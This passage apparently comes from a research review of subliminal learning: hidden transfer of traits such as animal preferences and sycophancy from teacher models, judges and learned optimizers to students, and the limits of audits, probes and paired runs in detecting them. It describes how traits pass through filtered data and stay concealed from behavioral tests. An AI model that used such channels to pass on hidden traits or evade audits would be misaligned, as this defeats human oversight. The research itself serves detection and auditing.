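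The signal lies partly in which numbers the teacher tends to choose. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. This removed all patterns in the order of the numbers. In three small Pythia models, the random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In four larger OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%, so order and context can matter as well.

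A program can sometimes recover the trait from the numbers, even though a reader can't see it there. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would make a set of number sequences most likely. Their method first finds a prompt made of arbitrary numerical inputs, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the wordings that fit the data best. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the teacher's animal. The method also worked on some datasets from which the student had not picked up the trait, so testing a student can miss a signal in its training data.

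A student model sometimes gains another trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much each of 30 traits increased in the student after training. A teacher told to prefer emerald, for example, could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Another trait increased more than the teacher's in 678 of 900 evaluations, but the teacher's trait still came first about one time in four, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance. Students seem to pick up a general leaning, such as a liking for greenish colors, along with the specific preference.

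In all of these studies, the teacher is a learned trainer only in the broad sense that it supplies training data.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, and they proved a theorem that suggests why. According to Tang and colleagues, the theorem shows that when a student and teacher have the same starting weights, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student, under suitable conditions, in a direction aligned with the teacher's change.

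A simplified version with a squared-error loss contains the main idea. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's number outputs respond to each weight. Near the starting point, the teacher's number outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. The student's first gradient step is then η·JᵀJΔ, and its product with the teacher's change is

Δ · (η·JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

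The product is never negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about.

In a simple example, the teacher and student are copies of a model with two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The model's liking for cats is a, and its number output is a + b. Training the teacher to like cats changes a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student trains only on the number output. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally until they add up to 1, so a ends at 0.5 and the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for cats. If a different model's number output were b − a, training it to output 1 would give a = −0.5, a dislike of cats.

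The theorem covers teachers that acquired their trait through a change in weights. In the most common version of the experiment, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Feng and colleagues describe an alternative explanation, in which the student learns an internal shift that imitates the effect of the prompt.

A shared start also turns out not to be strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that had been fine-tuned to prefer an animal, and varied what the two models had in common. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical gain in those cases:

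| Relation between teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

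Even the lowest of these percentages is well above chance. But the gains are far smaller when the models differ, and the medians exclude runs that failed to beat the controls.

Tang and colleagues also tested a more direct channel, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. This is closer to a learned trainer that sets targets, such as DiscoRL's meta-network. It needed less training than learning from numbers, and a few hundred texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. The channel is also less hidden, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. Removing these names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

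### Whether the effect is an artifact of LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA training. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weakened at low and high ranks, and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights.

The transfer of a trait from teacher to student also depended heavily on context. Researchers trained Qwen students, using Qwen's standard system prompt, on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. Students with rank-32 adapters named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. The original model named it 8.9% of the time. In similar experiments with cats and eagles, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect.

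Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern across ranks to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as the rank increased.

They also found that transfer requires more data when all the weights are trained. With 25,800 sequences, a fully trained student named the cat only 3% of the time. With 500,000, transfer was strong in full training and at every adapter rank they tested. Repeating a small dataset many times didn't have the same effect. They argue that a small adapter, a penalty on large changes or a large dataset makes it harder to memorize individual sequences, and so favors a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as a liking for cats.

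Other results count against the LoRA explanation. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights with plain SGD. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that training on numbers typically multiplied the probability of the trait answer by about 48 at rank 8 and still by about 31 at rank 256.

LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, but Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is sensitive to the training set-up. Feng and colleagues reported each rank at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, which shows whether transfer can happen but not how often it would happen in ordinary training. They also tested their students with the same default system prompt as in training, so their results don't contradict the finding about context.

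### Preferences that travel through a judge's scores

In subliminal learning, the student trains on something the teacher wrote or predicted. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) tested whether scores alone can transmit a preference. The student writes a list of numbers or invented words, and a judge with a favorite animal scores it. The judge is a copy of the student's base model, given its preference by a system prompt or fine-tuning. The student never sees anything the judge writes.

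Training uses GRPO. The student generates eight lists for each prompt, and each list's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge would have generated it. GRPO compares each score with the group's average and makes lists with above-average scores more likely.

This training changes the student in many ways that have nothing to do with animals. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs. Both started from the same weights, but one had a judge that preferred, say, elephants and the other a judge that preferred tigers. They measured B, the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" in answers about favorite animals, and computed

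S = ½ (change in B under the elephant judge − change in B under the tiger judge)

Kim and Choi illustrate the scale of the effect with an example in which B rises by 0.05 under the elephant judge and falls by 0.02 under the tiger judge, so S is 0.035. The ratio of the two animals' probabilities then differs between the students by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07. This is a small effect. If one student were equally likely to choose either animal, the other would choose the elephant about 51.7% of the time.

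The experiment covered 48 settings, combining two student models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. In two settings, the student broke the rules for writing lists too often for the results to be usable. In 17 of the others, the student's preference moved in the judge's direction by a statistically reliable amount, though about one of the 17 is expected to be a false positive. Six of the 17 used only numbers.

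Kim and Choi explain the successes and failures with four stages:

1. **Emission.** The judge's preference has to affect its scores. This happened in 45 of the 46 usable settings. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or numbers of a certain size.
2. **Absorption.** The lists the judge favors must be ones that become more likely when the student's preference shifts towards the animal. If they become less likely, the first update pushes the preference the other way.
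3. **Transfer.** These small pushes have to add up over 80 updates, even though the student's lists change during training. In some settings the direction of the push reversed along the way.
4. **Behavior.** The shift has to reach the words the student would actually use in an answer. The animals named in sampled answers changed in the judge's direction in only two settings, and the evidence for these changes is weak given how many settings were tested.

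To check that the preference itself caused the transfer, the researchers split the reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the difference between them. Training on the average alone removed the transfer in both settings tested. The students still changed as much overall as they had with the full reward, so the preference had passed to them through the small difference between the judges' scores.

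As in subliminal learning, the relationship between the models mattered. Judges built on a different or larger model still showed their preference in their scores, but favored different lists than the student's own judge did. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of these settings, though they could have missed small effects.

They then repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six of the 12 settings showed a reliable shift at the end of training, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. Judging by the student's probabilities, its choices changed by at most about one percentage point. So a judge can pass on an undesirable disposition through scores for meaningless strings, but its designer can't rely on the direction of the effect.

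The judge is closer to a learned trainer than a teacher that writes numbers is, because it scores the student's own attempts throughout training. But nobody meta-trained it to train other models, and a standard optimizer computed the updates. Its scores were much finer than the 1-to-10 ratings that language-model judges often give, and such coarse ratings might hide differences this small.

### What the optimizer contributes

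The choice of optimizer affects hidden transfer even when the optimizer is hand-designed. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, students trained for 4,500 steps on 10,000 repeated sequences picked up the teacher's preference with AdamW but not with SGD. Students trained with SGD did pick it up when given 100,000 different sequences.

The theorem about shared starting points gives no guarantee for an optimizer that rescales the gradient. Suppose the teacher's two weights change by (2, −1), and the output is again their sum. The teacher's output rises by 1, and plain gradient descent moves the student in the direction (1, 1). The dot product of this direction with the teacher's change is 2 − 1 = 1, so the student moves partly towards the teacher. If an optimizer moves the second weight three times as far, the direction becomes (1, 3) and the dot product becomes 2 − 3 = −1, so the student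 moves away from the teacher. A learned optimizer could therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse a transfer that starts in the data.

The experiment closest to a test of a learned optimizer is in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026), which examines an optimizer's memory. Xu trained one copy of a small language model on numbers from an owl-loving teacher model and another on neutral numbers, then copied only AdamW's running average of the gradient from the first run into the second. This left the second model's weights and outputs unchanged at first, but the weights began to drift as training continued on data without the owl signal. Copying both the weights and the running average reproduced the full effect on behavior.

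Later training determined what this stored signal did. Xu continued training from the same state in three specially designed ways, and the effects on the preference for owls, measured on a logarithmic scale, were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. In seven runs with six ordinary continuations each, 29 of the 42 effects were positive and 13 were negative.

Many learned optimizers have longer memories than Adam. With Adam's usual decay rate of 0.9, a gradient's weight in the running average falls to about 0.003% of its initial value after 100 steps. In an average over roughly 1,000 steps, such as the longest one in Celo2, it is still about 90%. A learned optimizer could therefore store a signal from the data for longer. But the signal in Xu's experiment came from the teacher's numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that an optimizer can add a preference that isn't in the data.

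### Tests that would settle the question

A search for experiments on hidden transfer through a learned optimizer or a hypernetwork found none. Existing methods could be adapted to test both.

Researchers could test whether a hypernetwork passes on traits by training two copies of a system like Doc-to-LoRA, each with its own teacher. Both teachers would have the document in their prompts, but one prompt would also express a love of owls and the other a love of cats. A filter would remove every question and answer that mentions animals. After training, each hypernetwork would generate adapters from the same new documents on unrelated subjects, such as bridges. If models with the first set of adapters showed a stronger preference for owls than models with the second, a hypernetwork would have passed on a trait that appears neither in the documents nor visibly in its training answers.

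SHINE's adapters have a large part in common, which is an obvious place to look for the trait. In a follow-up, researchers could subtract the average adapter and check whether the preference disappears.

Testing whether a learned optimizer passes on a trait requires a different experiment, because the trait must not come from the target model's data. Researchers would meta-train two optimizers from the same initial weights φ, on the same tasks and with the same inner loss. The only difference would be the meta-objective, which would reward a different trait in the finished target models for each optimizer. Researchers would then freeze both optimizers and use them to train new models on tasks absent from meta-training, with data that fits either trait equally well. The new models would have to reach similar losses, since a difference in how well they trained could otherwise be mistaken for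 a difference in values.

The first version of the experiment could use images instead of language. One meta-objective would reward classifiers that rely on the shape of a digit, and the other would reward classifiers that rely on a bright pixel. If the two optimizers produced the same difference between classifiers on new images with a different kind of shortcut, they would have passed on a general bias. Researchers could then test whether such a bias extends to language models choosing between honest and flattering answers.

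This test rewards the trait, so a positive result would show only that a learned optimizer can pass it to the models it trains. Showing that transfer also happens by accident would require optimizers whose meta-objectives don't include the trait. If deliberate meta-training failed to produce transfer, accidental transfer through the same design would be much less likely.

Either test would need many repetitions. Kim and Choi used 8 to 28 pairs of runs per setting to look for shifts of a few percent. Meta-training twenty pairs of optimizers would take about 180 GPU-hours if each optimizer needed as much compute as Celo2, which is practical for the image version. Meta-training on language models would take more. A negative result from only a few pairs would rule out a large effect, such as the 87% preference for cats, but not one as small as the shift Kim and Choi measured.

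## Whether opacity accumulates when models train models

A hidden trait does less harm if someone finds it before the model is deployed. The chance of finding it depends on the model's opacity. Opacity here means how much an auditor with full access cannot find out about what the weights compute, why training produced those weights, and what the trainer would do on another task.

A system can be clear in one of these respects and opaque in another. AdamW is a few lines of arithmetic, and anyone with the data, the code and the random seeds can rerun an AdamW training run step by step. Neither fact tells an auditor what a large language model computes. The table compares the four kinds of trainer:

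| Trainer | What the weights compute | Why training produced them | What the trainer would do on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed optimizer | Partly clear from inspecting and testing the model | Log of the run, plus a short formula for each step | Formula is clear, but its effect on the solution needs testing |
| Learned optimizer | Same | Log of the run, but each step depends on a trained network | Needs testing, especially on longer runs and larger models |
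| Hypernetwork | Same, if the tools work on generated weights | No training steps of the model's own, only the condition and the hypernetwork's training | Needs testing, but each test takes only a forward pass |
| Weight generator | Same, if the tools work on generated weights | No training steps of the model's own, only random noise, the generator and its zoo | Needs testing, and often fails outside the zoo's tasks |

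The last column isn't fully clear even for hand-designed optimizers. Muon's formula is public, but it took experiments to show that networks trained with it can rely on a bright pixel instead of the shape of a digit.

### Tracing a model back to its data

Data attribution is one way to find out why a model turned out as it did. It estimates how the finished model would differ if its developers had left out a particular training example at a particular step. For SGD, the resulting change in the loss on a test example is approximately

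η · g_testᵀ · [product of (I − ηH) over all later steps] · g_example

where g_example is the gradient of the omitted example at that step, g_test is the gradient of the test example at the end of training, and H is the matrix of second derivatives at each later step. The same product makes meta-gradients explode. With one weight, a steepness of 1 and η = 0.1, each later step multiplies an example's effect by 0.9, so about 35% of it remains after ten steps.

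The attribution formula has to match the optimizer that trained the model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing methods assume SGD even for models trained with AdamW. They scored how closely the ranking of examples by estimated effect matched the ranking by true effect, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. In one test on GPT-2, the SGD formula scored 0.37 and a formula for AdamW scored 0.73. *OptiSelect* (2026) cites evidence that attribution scores without Adam's rescaling favor long examples with large gradients over the examples that mattered.

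Even the right formula can fail, as the AdamW version did when it scored only 0.09 on a small image classifier trained with a high learning rate. Ordinary training is therefore already quite opaque in this respect. With a learned optimizer, an auditor would also have to differentiate through the optimizer's network at every step. Some meta-training already does this, so it is possible, but someone would have to derive and test the method for each design.

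### Reverse engineering a learned optimizer

Researchers can also study the learned optimizer itself. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2021), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues meta-trained a separate recurrent optimizer for each of four small tasks. The tasks were linear regression, a two-parameter test function with a curved valley, a network with 8,577 weights that separates two crescents of points, and a digit classifier with 82,250 weights. On its own task, each learned optimizer beat carefully tuned versions of momentum, Adam and RMSProp, an older method that, like Adam, scales each weight's step.

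Their main tool was a plot of the optimizer's updates against a range of gradients, with its hidden state frozen. For gradient descent, this gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. A curve that flattens at both ends indicates clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients. Momentum shifts the whole line up or down, and an adaptive learning rate changes its slope. The learned optimizers used clipping, momentum and adaptive learning rates.

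To study how the hidden state changes, the researchers looked for fixed points, where it stays put as long as the gradient is constant. Near such a point, the network behaves almost like a simple linear rule. With a state of one number h, the rule is

h_new = λh + g

If λ is between 0 and 1, past gradients fade gradually, as with ordinary momentum. The eigenvalues of the linear rule play the role of λ, so the researchers could read the optimizer's momentum settings from them. For some optimizers, the main eigenvalue exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum setting.

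On two tasks, the hidden state also drifted when the gradient was zero, and the slope of the plot changed as it drifted. These optimizers had learned their own learning-rate schedules. Large gradients also pushed the state towards regions with a flatter slope, an effect similar to RMSProp's but produced by a new mechanism.

The optimizer for the digit classifier, the largest of the four tasks, was harder to explain. It could settle at many points along a line, and several eigenvalues contributed to momentum. It also used different learning rates for different layers, but the researchers could not tell whether it was responding to the layers themselves or to something that varied with them. They write that they "still lack a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together.

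Newer designs leave less for an auditor to discover, because people built in much of what these recurrent optimizers had to learn. With Celo2, by Moudgil and colleagues, an auditor mainly has to understand how a small MLP combines its inputs into an update direction. The MLP is easier to analyze because it has no hidden state, but it has dozens of inputs, too many to plot in every combination.

### Turning the rule into something readable

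Another approach replaces the network with an equation. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, recorded the inputs and outputs of learned optimizers and used a genetic search to find short formulas that fit them. One formula, from an LSTM optimizer for digit classifiers, combines the last 20 gradients, limits large values, and multiplies the result by a step size of

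0.013 · e^(−0.835 · asinh(t))

where t is the step number and asinh is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm. The step size falls from 0.013 at the start to about 0.001 at step 10 and 0.000003 at step 10,000. If the formula holds that far, this optimizer would barely move late in a long run. An auditor can work this out without training anything.

The formulas are only approximate. The one for the best learned optimizer reproduced 88% of the variation in its updates. The shortfall may partly reflect the limits of the search, which recovered SGD exactly but reproduced only 89% of the variation for Adam and added spurious terms. When the formulas replaced the networks, the final loss rose from 0.08 to 0.09 for the best optimizer and from 0.19 to 0.33 for another.

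Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several ways to produce a learned rule. Besides distilling networks into formulas or other networks, they had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write rules as code, starting from a hand-designed one. These are their ratings, of which interpretability is a subjective judgment:

| How the rule is made | Interpretability | Experience needed from environments | Training time | Scalability |
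|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | Bad | High | Slow | Best |
| Network distilled into one of the same size | Bad | None extra | Slow | Good |
| Network distilled into a smaller one | Bad | None extra | Medium | Good |
| Network distilled into a formula | Medium | None extra | Medium to slow | Bad |
| Code written by a language model | Good | Low | Fast | Medium |

Formulas worked poorly for rules with many inputs. For a 20-input version of the learned optimizer OPEN, the search produced a formula that outputs −0.00041 plus a little random noise and barely depends on the gradient. The formula is easy to read, but it doesn't train agents and doesn't explain how OPEN trains them.

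The language model's rules came with explanations. Its replacement for PPO's penalty on large policy changes did better than the black-box version in new environments, but worse in those used for meta-training. The language model couldn't make good use of OPEN's unusual inputs, and its best rule for the recurrent version of OPEN was nearly the same as Adam. Goldie and colleagues did not try the language model on LPG because they had no suitable hand-designed rule to start from.

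In these tests, the readable rules that worked mostly resembled rules people already knew. Black-box networks were better at using many unfamiliar inputs, the case where an auditor most needs an explanation. But each result comes from a single meta-training run, and current language models are much stronger than o3-mini.

### Why opacity might accumulate

Suppose people write the optimizer that trains model A, A trains B, and B trains C. To explain why C has the weights it does, an auditor has to know how B trained it, and to explain B's behavior, the auditor has to know how A trained B. If the auditor can explain 90% of what happens at each stage, and these fractions multiply, the auditor can explain only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) after ten stages. This assumes that the effects of whatever the auditor missed at one stage persist through the later ones. If later stages erase those effects, a long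 chain may be no more opaque than a short one.

The main objection is that an auditor can inspect C directly, however it was made. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that interpretability methods work from activations, internal states or both. The last model in a lineage has these just as the first does. Some learned trainers also produce unusually clear networks, such as the simple tractor controllers that language models wrote.

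This objection is strong on the question of what the weights compute. Its weakness is that people develop and test their tools on ordinary models. One such tool, an introspector, is an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model describe in words what fine-tuning taught it. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that introspectors trained the standard way are less accurate when the inspected models were fine-tuned with a different learning rate or for a different number of passes through the data.

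Adding averages of fine-tuned models to the introspector's training set improved its performance. In one setting, the score for its descriptions rose from 3.95 to 4.24 out of 5. On AuditBench, whose models have been trained to hide what they learned, introspectors identified the hidden behavior 4.7 percentage points more often.

The models in these tests were all trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Generated adapters can differ from fine-tuned ones far more than a new learning rate would make them differ. SHINE's adapters, for example, change the target model's weights by about 25 times as much as fine-tuned ones do. It is not yet known whether introspectors work on generated adapters.

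Another reply to the objection is that there is less record of why the weights arose, even if the weights can be inspected. Suppose a model keeps recommending one brand. If it was fine-tuned in the ordinary way, an auditor can search the training data for the brand, estimate which examples mattered, and retrain without them. A target model generated by a hypernetwork is never explicitly optimized, as Han and colleagues note, so it has no training examples, loss curve or checkpoints of its own.

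Some questions become easier to answer, though. The auditor can delete a paragraph from the document and generate a new adapter in less than a second, far faster than retraining. If the model still recommends the brand whatever the document contains, the cause probably lies in the hypernetwork's own training. If a weight generator uses PCA, an auditor can work out a mixture of zoo networks that matches its output and look up how each was trained, but it is harder to explain why the generator produced that mixture.

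### A trait followed for ten generations

The best evidence on whether a hidden influence fades over generations comes from lineages of ordinary language models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the subliminal learning step ten times in each of three lineages. The first teacher in each lineage was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to prefer owls. Every later generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on filtered number sequences generated by the previous one.

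They tested each model in two ways, using 20 questions that ask it to choose an animal. One test counts the answers that mention an owl, which the original model never did in 300 answers. The other is an activation probe. For a model M and a question q, it computes

v · [h(M, q) − h(original model, q)]

where h is the list of activations at the end of the question. The direction v is the average shift in activations that owl training caused in the teachers of the other two lineages. The table gives the averages for the three lineages, with the probe as a percentage of the teachers' score:

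| | Teachers | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention an owl | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Activation probe | 100% | about 75% | 57.5% |

After the first step, the share of owl answers fell by an average of about 10% per generation, from 55.6% to 21.1% over the next nine generations. At that rate, owls would still make up about 7% of answers after 20 generations. But the decline slowed from about 14% per generation in the first half to 7% in the second, and a curve that levels off at 23% fits the results slightly better than one that falls to zero. Ten generations are too few to tell which curve is right.

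The students had all trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the generation-ten models mentioned an owl in none of 180 answers. The probe was still positive on all 20 questions, at about 30% of its strength with the prompt. The researchers then measured, with the default prompt, how a generation-ten student's activations differed from the original model's. They added this difference to the original model's activations as it answered without the prompt. At the strongest setting they report in detail, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, averaged over the three lineages.

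A behavioral test without the system prompt would therefore have missed the trait in a model that still carried it. But the concealment barely grew between the first generation and the tenth. Without the prompt, first-generation students already mentioned an owl in only 2 of 180 answers.

Records matter because the main probe needs the teachers, which an auditor with only the final model wouldn't have. Vo and colleagues tried to build an owl direction from the original model alone, by comparing its activations on owl questions and factual ones. By generation ten, this direction no longer gave a clearly positive result in two of the three lineages. A decoy direction, built from two sets of questions about dolphins, gave positive results, so a positive result alone doesn't identify the trait.

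A teacher's answers were also a poor guide to its effect as a trainer. Eight teachers that differed only in random seed all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, so their students would have received very different amounts of training data.

This study covers one model and one harmless trait. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three seeds because most of those teachers' answers passed the filter, so the figures don't describe a typical teacher. The trait spread through training data, and a hand-designed optimizer made all the updates, so a lineage of learned optimizers or hypernetworks could behave differently.

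Starting each generation from a fresh copy may also have kept the trait from growing. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own unfiltered text, using seven traits such as sycophancy and superstitious optimism. With fresh copies and ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. When models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed clear growth. Traits grew reliably only when training used DPO and each round continued from the previous round's weights. Carrying weights forward may therefore matter more than the number of stages.

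### Checks and what each would miss

The most direct check on a learned optimizer is a paired run, in which developers train the same model twice with the same starting weights and data order, once with the learned optimizer and once with AdamW, and compare how the two models behave. They also need repeated runs of each optimizer to see how much results vary by chance. In one comparison by Cortesi and colleagues, the typical difference between predictions was 0.040 for repeated runs with Adam, 0.012 for repeated runs with Muon and 0.054 between the two optimizers. The last figure is about twice the average of the other two but only 1.35 times the larger one, so how large the optimizer's effect appears depends on the baseline.

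Paired runs can reveal a difference only on inputs that someone tests. If an optimizer gave a model a preference that appears only with a certain system prompt, tests without that prompt would miss it. A trait that comes from the data could appear in both models and so not show up as a difference. The check also takes a lot of compute for large models, since it at least doubles the compute needed for training.

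Developers can also limit what a learned rule does, as Celo2's designers did with the size of each step. LPO, the learned replacement for PPO's penalty, has a stronger restriction. Its output can't be negative and is zero when the policy doesn't change, two of the conditions for some theoretical guarantees about training. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) goes further and considers only compact equations built from parts of known rules.

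Such limits hold whatever the network has learned, so an auditor doesn't have to understand the network. But they don't constrain the direction of the update, which can determine which of many equally good solutions a model reaches. A readable update rule doesn't make the resulting model readable either, since AdamW's rule is readable and the models it trains are still opaque.

An auditor who studies a formula distilled from a learned optimizer would miss any behavior the formula doesn't reproduce. Even small errors can matter if they are consistent. Suppose the learned optimizer's steps differ from the formula's by 1% of a normal step. Over 10,000 steps, random differences would typically add up to about one normal step, but differences that always point the same way would add up to 100 normal steps. Where the formula works well enough, the safest course is to train with it directly, since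 the auditor then knows the exact rule.

Activation probes can find a trait that behavioral tests miss, but the auditor usually has to know what to look for. Keeping the original model and every teacher in the lineage makes better probes possible. Even so, Madl (2026) found in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that no single audit works for every kind of hidden trait.

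One of Madl's checks compares a student's first update with the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. In a small digit classifier, it predicted almost perfectly which students would acquire more of the trait. It was unreliable for a language model's preference for a particular name. Madl removed the name from the training loss, but students still gave it an average probability of 0.40, about 2,500 times the original level, because related words carried the preference. Scanning the finished model for unusually likely words can detect such a preference.

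Sycophancy was harder to detect. Madl's training loss excluded the words that mark agreement and correction, but students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false statements. All four audits Madl tried missed this tendency in both model families tested.
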